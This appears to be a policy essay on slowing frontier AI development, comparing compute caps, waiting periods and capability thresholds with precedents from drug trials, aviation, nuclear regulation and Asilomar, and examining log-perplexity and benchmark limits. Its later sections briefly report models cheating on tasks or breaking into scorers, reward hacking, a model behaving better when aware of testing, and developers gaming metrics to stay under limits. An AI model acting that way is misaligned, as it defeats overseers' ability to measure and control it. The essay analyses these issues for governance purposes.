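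Leicht is right that "pacing" had no agreed meaning, but he exaggerates in saying that no one knew what it meant. Larsen and Dean published their proposal on the same day as his essay, and the four options were already three months old. The AI Futures Project uses the word to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. By that definition, a rule that makes companies test finished models for longer before public release isn't pacing, because they can keep building stronger ones in private. ChinaTalk draws the same distinction but thinks American regulation is heading toward release delays. A voter who hears that a politician supports a 90-day wait for new models could easily think it means a release delay.

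Leicht wants people to distinguish the types of pacing because each has its own supporters and opponents. Cloud customers, for instance, might welcome a rule that reserves 70% of a company's computers for them but oppose one that delays their next model. He expects governments to try some form of pacing soon, because they begin to worry about recursive self-improvement or because harmful incidents keep happening. Without clear distinctions, ministers and companies might discover only after an accident that they had agreed to different things.

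Lifland offers a way to sort the proposals by whether a limit depends on some condition, which safeguards it requires, which inputs to AI research it restricts, and what an auditor must verify. A research cap restricts an input unconditionally, while Amodei's fifth principle requires safeguards once a model reaches a threshold. Both count as pacing, but a government with the staff to enforce one may be unable to enforce the other.

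### Harmless work and the missing end date

A speed limit needs no definition of safety, so it also slows harmless work. Suppose one team wants to make speech recognition cheaper for deaf users while another trains agents to replace AI researchers. If both rely on the share of computing power the company uses for capabilities work, capping that share makes them compete for the same chips, and the company will probably favour whichever project earns more. A waiting period does less of this harm because customers get the new model at once and researchers can keep using the old one while they wait.

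A tax could reduce the harm from a cap. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, combines a hard cap on a company's total research computing with a progressive tax below it. It also limits individual training runs as a further protection against evasion. The cap is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as catastrophic misuse, while the tax is for broader harms that grow gradually as models improve and that society needs time to adapt to. A company with a valuable project could pay to use more chips, up to the cap. But the tax would favour profitable research over research that is useful but less profitable, so the speech recognition team might still lose out.

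The larger weakness is that a speed limit gives officials no way to tell when enough time has passed. Nobody derived the 90 days, the nine months or the 15% from a measurement of how long safety research will take. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait, but the agency would need a reason. The obvious one is evidence that the latest models are dangerous or that safety research has fallen behind, and officials would still have to judge safety to assess that evidence.

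Larsen and Dean say that the year gained by their cap would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to set up a more durable system. Amodei's wait would gain only a few months, and Lifland thinks many years are necessary. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by calling instead for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", whereas a speed limit would only postpone such AI.

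Like a pause, a research cap could end in a sudden jump, because companies could move their chips from customers back to research at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a restriction on training leads to rapid progress later only if governments suddenly reverse it or developers evade it, and only if developers can then largely catch up to where they would have been. A government can avoid a sudden reversal by raising the cap a few percentage points at a time, but it may not have the patience, especially if a new administration campaigned against the cap.

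Foreign competitors could also shorten the time available. ChinaTalk estimates that limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the United States' lead over China but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips falls back proportionally less. That makes a moderate national limit easier to defend than a very strict one. A longer limit would probably require an international agreement. IFP recommends using the existing dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them.

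### Why not use capability thresholds instead?

Amodei accepts a speed limit for AI that improves AI. For other AI development, he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power because thresholds reward careful developers. This is a real advantage, since a company under a uniform cap has much less commercial reason to spend money on safety.

The AI Futures Project largely agrees in principle. Its fourth option, which it considers the ideal, is to limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate how dangerous each company's work is, and the government might require that the work pose less than a 1% existential risk per month. Companies would then have a reason to adopt safer algorithms that were ten times less efficient. The project puts this option last because it needs more preparation and depends on subjective estimates, which an incompetent or malicious government could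 abuse. An official could favour one company more easily through a disputed risk estimate than through a count of chips.

Besides doubting that anyone can yet show that a powerful model is safe, Westover objects to starting with thresholds because some of the danger comes from research that never becomes a product. If a company with poor security discovers a much more efficient way to train models, thieves can take the method and build something harmful with it, even if the company never trains a dangerous model. A threshold on models would not stop the discovery, whereas a cap on research computing would make such discoveries less frequent, though it would not make them harder to steal.

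The two kinds of rule can also operate together. Amodei's outline includes both a waiting period and thresholds, as separate principles. A developer that had met every safety requirement would still have to wait 60 to 90 days before its new model could work on the next one. The remaining disagreement is about what should restrain developers while nobody can reliably tell whether they have met the requirements. Lifland would rather rely on a cap on research computing than on thresholds.

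## Whether advance criteria have reduced error in other fields

Supporters of thresholds assume that people judge better if they write the requirements before they know who has met them. Medical researchers, aircraft engineers and nuclear regulators have tried this, and biologists once halted some of their own experiments to write the rules. Their experience partly supports the assumption.

### Choosing the test after seeing the result

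People who choose a test after seeing the result tend to choose one that the result passes, and they need not be dishonest to do so. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers compare treated and untreated patients on 20 outcomes, such as strokes, blood pressure and days in hospital. By the usual statistical standard, each comparison has a one-in-40 chance of showing a benefit by luck. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one apparent benefit would be 1 − (39/40)²⁰, or about 40%. Real outcomes tend to move together, so the chance would be lower, but still well above one in 40.

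A researcher who finds fewer strokes will easily believe that strokes were the outcome the study was meant to measure. The sceptics' blog The NESS (2015) describes setting criteria in advance as a way to reduce "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning researchers' freedom to choose outcomes and comparisons after seeing the data. An AI developer that runs 20 safety tests and decides afterwards which ones matter has the same freedom.

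### Heart-disease trials before and after registration

A US law of 1997 created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers declare a trial's primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined how trial results changed around that time. They searched the grant records of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government funder, for trials of drugs or dietary supplements between 1970 and 2012. They kept only those with direct costs above $500,000 a year, because researchers publish most trials of that size even when the results disappoint. They found 55 such trials and recalculated every result in the same way.

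| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Trials registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

If the true success rate had stayed the same, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 2,000 times.

Of the 25 later trials, 12 showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those teams had been free to call that measure primary, 12 to 14 trials (48% to 56%) could have claimed success, depending on whether the two that succeeded on their actual primary outcome are among the 12. That range is close to the success rate before 2000. The comparison is still indirect, because Kaplan and Irvin did not show that any particular early team had switched outcomes, but they did find that 7 of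 the 30 early papers named no primary outcome.

Every later team registered in advance and no early team did, so the study cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the later trials' less favorable results. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60% before, 64% after), so a shift to testing drugs against effective alternatives does not seem to explain the difference. Company funding, which 23 of the 25 later trials had, would normally make favorable results more likely. They think a shortage of good new drugs is unlikely because regulators had already approved all the treatments. They find better routine care a more plausible explanation, since it leaves less room for a new drug to improve outcomes. The NHLBI had also become more involved in designing trials, and may have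 chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain.

Researchers in the early trials may also have chosen easier targets. By a rough count from the study's tables, the main outcome in 16 of the 30 early drug trials was a bodily measurement, such as blood pressure or artery width. That was true of only 4 of the 25 later trials, and the rest used illness or death. But the success rate among trials that used illness or death as the main outcome also fell, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so easier targets cannot explain most of the change.

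Trial size might explain some of it. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials, whose results tended to be less favourable than those of earlier, smaller trials. Only 33 of the 120 found a benefit on the primary outcome, but that proportion is still more than three times the NHLBI's later success rate.

Registration probably explains a good part of the fall, because almost half of the later teams had a favourable result that they could no longer present as the main one. Kaplan and Irvin themselves do not claim that registration caused the fall.

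Researchers can declare an outcome in advance and still choose the wrong one. One of the two later successes was a trial of treatment for Native Americans with diabetes. The treatment improved the thickness of an artery wall, as the team had hoped, but it did not reduce deaths or cardiovascular disease, and the treated patients had more adverse events.

Trial registration guards mainly against false claims of success. It would be a poor model for AI safety if people took it to mean that only declared tests count. Doctors would not ignore unexpected deaths in a trial whose registered primary outcome was blood pressure. Likewise, a developer should commit in advance to the tests a model must pass, but evaluators should still be able to stop a release if they find an unlisted danger.

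### One failure in a billion flight hours

Unlike medical researchers, who can count heart attacks, aircraft engineers cannot count the failures they fear most, because a good design almost never has them. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the following targets for an aircraft's systems.

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate |
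|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from accident rates and some rough assumptions. In the 1960s, British officials who were preparing to certify Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of these accidents, which gave an allowance of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. Checking every possible fault against a combined total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and divided the allowance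 equally:

(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

The FAA has kept this figure because aircraft designed under its guidance have been acceptably safe in service. That is reasonable, but there is no comparison group of modern airliners designed without targets, so nobody can tell how much the targets have contributed to that safety.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, far beyond any test programme. Engineers instead work out which combinations of smaller failures would cause a disaster, then calculate how likely each combination is from the parts' failure rates, which they know from experience. Suppose each of two hydraulic pumps fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A single burst pipe that disables both would make this calculation wrong, so the engineers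 must also look for shared causes.

The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability of failure. With narrow exceptions, no single failure, however unlikely, may lead to a catastrophe. The FAA also gives little weight to a very low calculated probability if experience suggests that the failure can happen. Some systems, including complex software, have too many possible states to test every one. For these, the manufacturer checks that its requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them, with more rigour where an error could do more damage.

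The method doesn't work for everything on an aircraft. Evacuations vary so much that the FAA could not define suitable scenarios for judging escape slides and emergency lights by probability. It requires particular design features or specific reliability tests for this equipment instead. An agency regulating a general-purpose AI model would face a similar problem with most of the model's uses.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

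Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, false readings from one sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The rule against single failures applies only to failures with catastrophic effects, and Boeing had rated an MCAS malfunction as less severe. It assumed that pilots would recognize the problem within seconds and correct it. That rating allowed Boeing to rely on a single sensor.

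The FAA had delegated much of the judging to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, and that Boeing had not shared this result with the FAA. The numerical targets were decades old and predated the aircraft's design, but they did not prevent the crashes, because Boeing largely decided how severe the failure was. That rating determined which test the aircraft had to pass, so Boeing's role was close to choosing the test after seeing the result.

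The FAA delegates to manufacturers because their engineers know the design best and the agency has too few specialists to check everything. AI regulators would have the same difficulty. After the crashes, Congress passed a law on aircraft certification, and the FAA revised its guidance in 2024, partly to carry out an instruction in that law. The revised guidance puts more emphasis on clearly documenting certain failures and how quickly pilots respond to them.

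Regulators around the world also grounded the MAX. In the United States the grounding lasted 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors and the FAA had approved new pilot training. This was a pause with exit conditions, but it applied to one type of aircraft with a fault investigators had already identified.

### Reactor targets that followed an accident

American regulators licensed nuclear reactors for years without a numerical safety target. Congress required "adequate protection" of the public in 1954 but left the regulator to decide what that meant. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk of a plant until 1975. Engineers instead made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and added several layers of protection.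 The push for numerical goals came after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986. For a person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The same proportion applies to cancer deaths. These risks are awkward to calculate for each plant, so the commission's staff use simpler figures. Serious damage to a reactor's core should happen at most once in 10,000 years of operation, which allows about one damaged core per century across a hundred reactors. A large early release of radioactivity should happen at most once in 100,000 years of operation.

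The Conditional AI Safety Treaty's limit of one in 50,000 a year, which its drafters took from nuclear reactors, lies between the two American figures. But the NRC does not use either figure to license plants. In 1990 its commissioners decided that the calculations were too uncertain for that purpose. The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough, and a plant gets its licence by complying with those regulations. So even the field that did most to develop such risk calculations has not relied on them in the way the treaty's drafters propose.

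The commission also once set a threshold before defining what it would measure. Its 1986 policy included a guideline that a "large release" of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define the term. The staff spent years trying to define it and found that any definition, combined with that frequency, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals the guideline was meant to serve. In 1993 the commission let them stop. OpenAI and Amodei have left both the thresholds and much of the measurement open, so they could still avoid this mistake by deciding what to measure before they set thresholds.

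The goals cover only deaths, so an accident that made a region uninhabitable without killing anyone would not violate them. NRC staff cited Chernobyl as evidence that contaminated land can do major harm to society. In 2000 they nevertheless recommended against a numerical goal for contamination, because they could not predict it well enough. People who write criteria for AI may also be tempted to leave out harms that are hard to calculate.

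### Medical AI that changes after approval

A reactor may run for decades with few changes to its basic design, but developers retrain AI models often. In the United States, a maker of AI medical software would normally need a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant change. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, the maker can avoid these repeated submissions for changes covered by a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has accepted. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* says that a plan contains the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects.

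The maker of the program that examines photographs of moles might plan to retrain it every six months on new photographs. The plan could set criteria for each new version before it exists, requiring it to meet the hospital's limits on missed melanomas and to do at least as well as the version it replaces. If a new version failed, doctors would continue with the old one.

A plan like this is possible because the program's intended use stays the same, so the original test also works for later versions and doctors can compare errors across versions. If the maker also wanted the program to recommend treatments, the maker would need to file a new submission. The test for missed melanomas would not measure bad treatment advice, and nobody would yet have decided how much bad advice was acceptable. A developer of a general-purpose model is in the same position whenever training produces an ability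 the developer did not plan.

Even when the test is fixed in advance, the maker can keep trying until a version passes, so it also has to cap the number of attempts. In a test group with 50 melanomas, a version whose true miss rate is twice the allowed limit has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the maker tests ten such versions, each on new patients, the chance that at least one passes is roughly 40%.

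The FDA's scheme has little track record so far. The agency issued the final version of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that such guidance creates no legally enforceable duties.

### Asilomar, where the halt came first

Scientists stopped work to write criteria in only one of the cases here, which the Future of Life Institute cited as the precedent for its pause. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. The experiments included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause tumours.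 Nobody was known to have been harmed by such work. The halt was voluntary, and scientists generally respected it.

In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They sorted experiments by estimated danger and matched each level with precautions, from ordinary laboratory practice to specially sealed rooms. They also wanted riskier experiments to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the approach into detailed guidelines that researchers had to follow to receive its funding. It relaxed them over the following years as researchers gained experience without a known disaster.

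Some of the rules worked as if-then commitments. They allowed certain experiments only with suitably weakened bacteria, which did not exist at the time of the conference. Those experiments had to wait until 1976, when researchers developed a strain that the authorities would certify.

The halt lasted about seven months before the conference, not much longer than the six months that the 2023 letter's signatories requested. But the biologists had several advantages. They could describe the worrying experiments in a few sentences, and microbiologists already knew how to contain dangerous germs. The field was fairly small, and few people in it had a product to sell. AI developers have much more money at stake, and they don't yet have an agreed way to contain a model smarter than they are.

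Asilomar is better evidence that a temporary halt can end with workable rules than that the rules prevented harm. No known epidemic came from recombinant DNA, but the danger may have been small from the start, and some of the scientists who signed the 1974 letter later thought they had exaggerated it. The participants also largely set aside deliberate misuse, which is one of the main fears about AI.

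### What general-purpose AI lacks

People can say in advance what would count as failure for a drug, an aircraft or a program that checks moles, because each has a known purpose. This is harder for general-purpose models, which have no single known purpose. A threshold for one dangerous ability partly avoids the problem, because helping a novice make a pathogen is a failure whatever the model is for. Aircraft engineers similarly start from a list of harmful failures. AI developers therefore have a sound reason to write such thresholds in advance, but only for harms that someone has thought of.

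AI also lacks a long record of failures. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail because many similar pumps have failed before. AI developers now have some serious incidents to learn from, including the attack on Hugging Face, and mandatory disclosure of the kind Amodei proposes would reveal more. But a weak model's failures are a poor guide to how a much stronger one will fail. The biologists at Asilomar had no long record either, so they started with strict rules and relaxed them later. An AI regulator could do the same if it had containment as dependable as a sealed laboratory.

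An outside judge is the easiest of the three for governments to supply. The FDA can refuse an application and the FAA can ground an aircraft, whereas OpenAI judges its own models. The licensed testers and independent evaluators that Amodei proposes would partly fix this. Given what happened with the 737 MAX, those evaluators should insist on seeing the raw test results and deciding for themselves how dangerous a failure would be.

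## Whether a capability limit can be measured

An if-then rule works only if people can agree on when its condition has been met, and AI ability has no accepted unit of measurement. OpenAI has suggested using log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, to set a common limit.

### What log-perplexity measures

A language model gives every possible next token, a word or part of a word, a probability. To score the model, a tester takes text that it did not train on and looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the log-perplexity is

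*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A lower score is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score 0. Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. The negative natural logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average is 1.03. A model that gave every correct token a probability of about 36% would get the same score, since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36. This is lower than the ordinary average of 50% because the logarithm gives extra weight to bad predictions.

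Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on 22 November 2026. The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's code, which it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability of each correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation | About 0.99 | 37% |
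| GPT-4, which could make good use of written reasoning | About 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects the next major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

The last column assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice in machine learning. With base 2, the probabilities would be about 50%, 53%, 59% and 62%.

These small differences add up over a passage. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means the model gives a typical 100-token passage about three million (e¹⁵) times as much probability. Following the reasoning in a proof probably helps a model predict the next line that well.

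Pachocki trusts log-perplexity partly because it has stayed useful as models improved. By the time of GPT-4, developers had largely exhausted the benchmarks from GPT-2's time, while log-perplexity kept falling and new abilities kept appearing. Developers can also measure it before later training begins, so it can serve as an early warning. Pachocki does not know what abilities will appear at 0.68 to 0.70, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

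There may be little time to agree on a limit in that range. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, which show log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI's unreleased November model had reached 0.732. At the faster rate, its successors would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the slower rate, they would reach 0.70 in roughly one and a half years and 0.68 in roughly two and a half.

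The faster rate may not last. gw (2026) argues in a LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. In a broadly similar explanation, Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and computing, and a smaller part to AI's help. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI used a small amount of test text. Anthropic has since published a curve based on its own measurements, and it also steepened in 2026, which makes an artefact less likely.

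### Comparing one company's score with another's

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. The first is that companies use different test texts and training data, so comparing their scores directly can be very misleading. In Anthropic's figures, its first Claude model, from March 2023, scored 0.313, far lower than OpenAI's best model in November 2026. A lower score is supposed to indicate a better model, but nobody thinks the old Claude is better. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief also objects that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.

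The way a model divides text into tokens also affects its measured loss. Suppose two models each give the word "unbelievable" a total probability of 25%. The first treats it as one token and has a loss of 1.39. The second splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 50%, and has a loss of 0.69 per token. The second model's loss per token is half as large, although both predicted the word equally well. GPT-4o divides text differently from GPT-4, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published curve does not correct for this.

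Dividing the total loss by the number of characters fixes this problem, because "unbelievable" has 12 characters however a model splits it. Both models then score 0.116. The models must also be tested on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make a shared dataset fairly easily. They are probably right about the practical work, but the choice of text would favour some companies. Pachocki notes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. A developer could exploit this by leaving most code until later training, so a shared dataset should cover many kinds of text and remain secret.

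Random error is a smaller problem. If a model solves half the tasks in a 100-task benchmark, its score has a standard error of five percentage points. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5, the average loss over a million independent tokens has a standard error of 0.0015. Tokens in real text are not independent, so the error would be larger, but a tester can reduce it by using more text.

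### A number with no particular danger attached

The second weakness is that log-perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. A limit of 0.70 would have an exact measure and threshold, but nobody could say which harm it prevented. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers also object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

How much this matters depends on what the limit is for. Larsen and colleagues think developers should slow down now because alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate. For them, a limit on log-perplexity is useful because it slows development, even if models don't become dangerous at that limit. Someone who wants to stop only dangerous models has more reason to object. The record since GPT-3.5 makes it plausible that a lower score will bring new abilities, but it gives no reason to think that models become dangerous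 between 0.71 and 0.70.

### What happens after pretraining

The third weakness Pachocki identifies is that the measure doesn't capture progress from later training, including the move to reasoning models. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), made this his first objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives these figures for OpenAI's models.

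| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

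This is a decisive argument against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". The two companies therefore disagree less than they might seem to. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to basing a limit on it without other measures.

### The unknown floor

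The fourth weakness is that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Even a perfect model could not predict all text with certainty. For example, a programmer may call a variable "total" or "sum" for no reason that appears in the earlier code. Log-perplexity therefore cannot reach 0 on real text, and better models can only reduce the part above the unknown minimum.

Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.69. If the floor is 0.50, the reducible loss falls by 27%, from 0.26 to 0.19. If the floor is 0.60, it falls by 44%, from 0.16 to 0.09. The same improvement of 0.07 from GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 would have removed only 14% of the reducible loss with a floor of 0.50, or 18% with a floor of 0.60.

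Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If so, limits set at equal intervals would each allow a larger leap than the last. Developers could instead let each step remove, say, a quarter of the loss above the floor. From a loss of 0.76, the next limit would be 0.72 if the floor is 0.60, but about 0.70 if the floor is 0.50. A cautious regulator who did not know the floor would assume it is high and allow the smaller step.

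### Making a model look weaker than it is

A capability limit gives developers a reason to want bad test scores. Larsen and colleagues give the absurd example of a model that never writes the letter "Z". The model could be extremely capable, but it gives every "Z" a probability of zero, so a single "Z" in the test text would make its log-perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice this trick immediately, but subtler versions would be harder to detect.

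Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can worsen the score while giving up almost nothing. 机器之心 lists several ways to do this. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining, and changing that schedule could raise the loss without harming the final product. A developer could also add other training goals, or use text diffusion, which refines a whole passage instead of predicting one token after another. Customers wouldn't complain, because they don't choose a model for its pretraining loss. To lower the model's score on a broad set of benchmarks, the developer would have to sell a worse product or deceive the auditors, who would have a better chance of detecting the deception.

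Larsen and colleagues point out that a company may have good reasons for some of these changes, such as predicting several tokens at once or dividing text differently, so auditors may not be able to say what counts as gaming. They suggest that auditors read the training programs and data, and perhaps give the model a little extra training to reveal abilities that the developer has hidden. If the loss then falls sharply, the first score was misleading. This seems workable against crude tricks, though it might fail against a model trained on unusual data from the start. Auditors would also need access to the pretrained model, which is among a developer's most valuable secrets.

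### What a loss limit would encourage

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining could push developers towards more dangerous training methods. They could apply very intensive reinforcement learning to a smaller pretrained model, or even move some next-token prediction into that later stage. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model earns rewards. A mistake in one reward can teach a model to earn it in ways its developer did not intend.

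As evidence, Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives their scores for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, where lower is better: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with stronger pretraining did better. But four models from one company are a small sample, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because of the audit. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. He also concedes that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which is a reason to limit pretraining.

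Larsen and colleagues reach a related conclusion without relying on those scores. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They think that system could then most likely build even smarter ones without crossing the loss limit.

They also worry that researchers would keep finding better ways to pretrain models while the limit was in force, and that companies would have a reason to save those methods until it rose. Someone could steal the methods in the meantime, or one company could break the agreement and catch up quickly. A cap on research computing carries a similar risk, and a waiting period leaves companies with a stronger model they have not yet used. The loss limit might produce a somewhat smaller jump than a cap on all capabilities, since later training could continue.

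They conclude that the proposal would be "good, but less good than other pacing proposals". They analysed a simple version in which no developer trains a model with a lower score for at least the next few months, with a reasonable third party as judge. They would favour it much more if it also restricted progress in pretraining methods. That would reduce the stockpile, but auditors would have to examine research as well as finished models, and log-perplexity would no longer be enough to check compliance.

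### Benchmarks that depend on the scorer

Measures of finished models include the effects of later training, but they depend heavily on how testers run the test. METR estimated in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon (the length of task it completes about half the time) of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the testers counted cheating. If horizons double every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest figures is about a year and a half of progress.

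In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails the other three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards the runs with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model's 50% time horizon is therefore below 16 hours by the first method and above it by the other two.

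Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants the work done, but with a safety limit, it could let a developer stay under the limit with a model that cheats more. A model that breaks into the scoring program has shown an ability that a regulator should care about, even if it has not shown that it can do the assigned task. Testers should probably report such runs separately and have them trigger a separate review.

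A model's benchmark score can also depend on the software used to test it. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard test software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of earlier steps. If a limit had been set at 80%, Astra would have exceeded it only with the second setup.

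Testing every model with the same standard software is fairer for comparing models from different companies. For a capability limit, the higher score a model gets with the software that suits it best is more informative, because users will also look for that software. That score may become outdated if someone later writes better software, so a regulator would need either a margin below the limit or regular retesting.

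The choice of tasks can also change the apparent rate of progress. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research organization Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures. Progress accelerated on three of them, but not on an index based on the benchmark WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. A developer choosing tests for its own limit would have a reason to prefer WeirdML, because progress on it did not accelerate.

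Time horizons estimated from work inside AI companies are much shorter than those estimated from benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's website, uses data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The estimates are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

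Part of the gap arises because METR counts the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. Even if that explained a full factor of ten, the benchmark estimates would still be three or four times too long. The essay also finds that the horizon in OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from benchmarks predict, so the gap has been widening. A constant gap would not matter much, because a regulator could set the limit on the benchmark's scale. METR acknowledges part of this difficulty in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

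### Computing thresholds in law

Lawmakers avoided most of these problems by counting the arithmetic operations in a training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this was attractive because large runs needed scarce chips and a lot of energy, which governments could track, and because researchers could roughly predict a model's abilities from the size of its run. A developer can also calculate this count before training begins.

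California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to identify frontier models and impose safety duties, according to 机器之心. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases far less. These included models that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if nothing limited the speed of its research.

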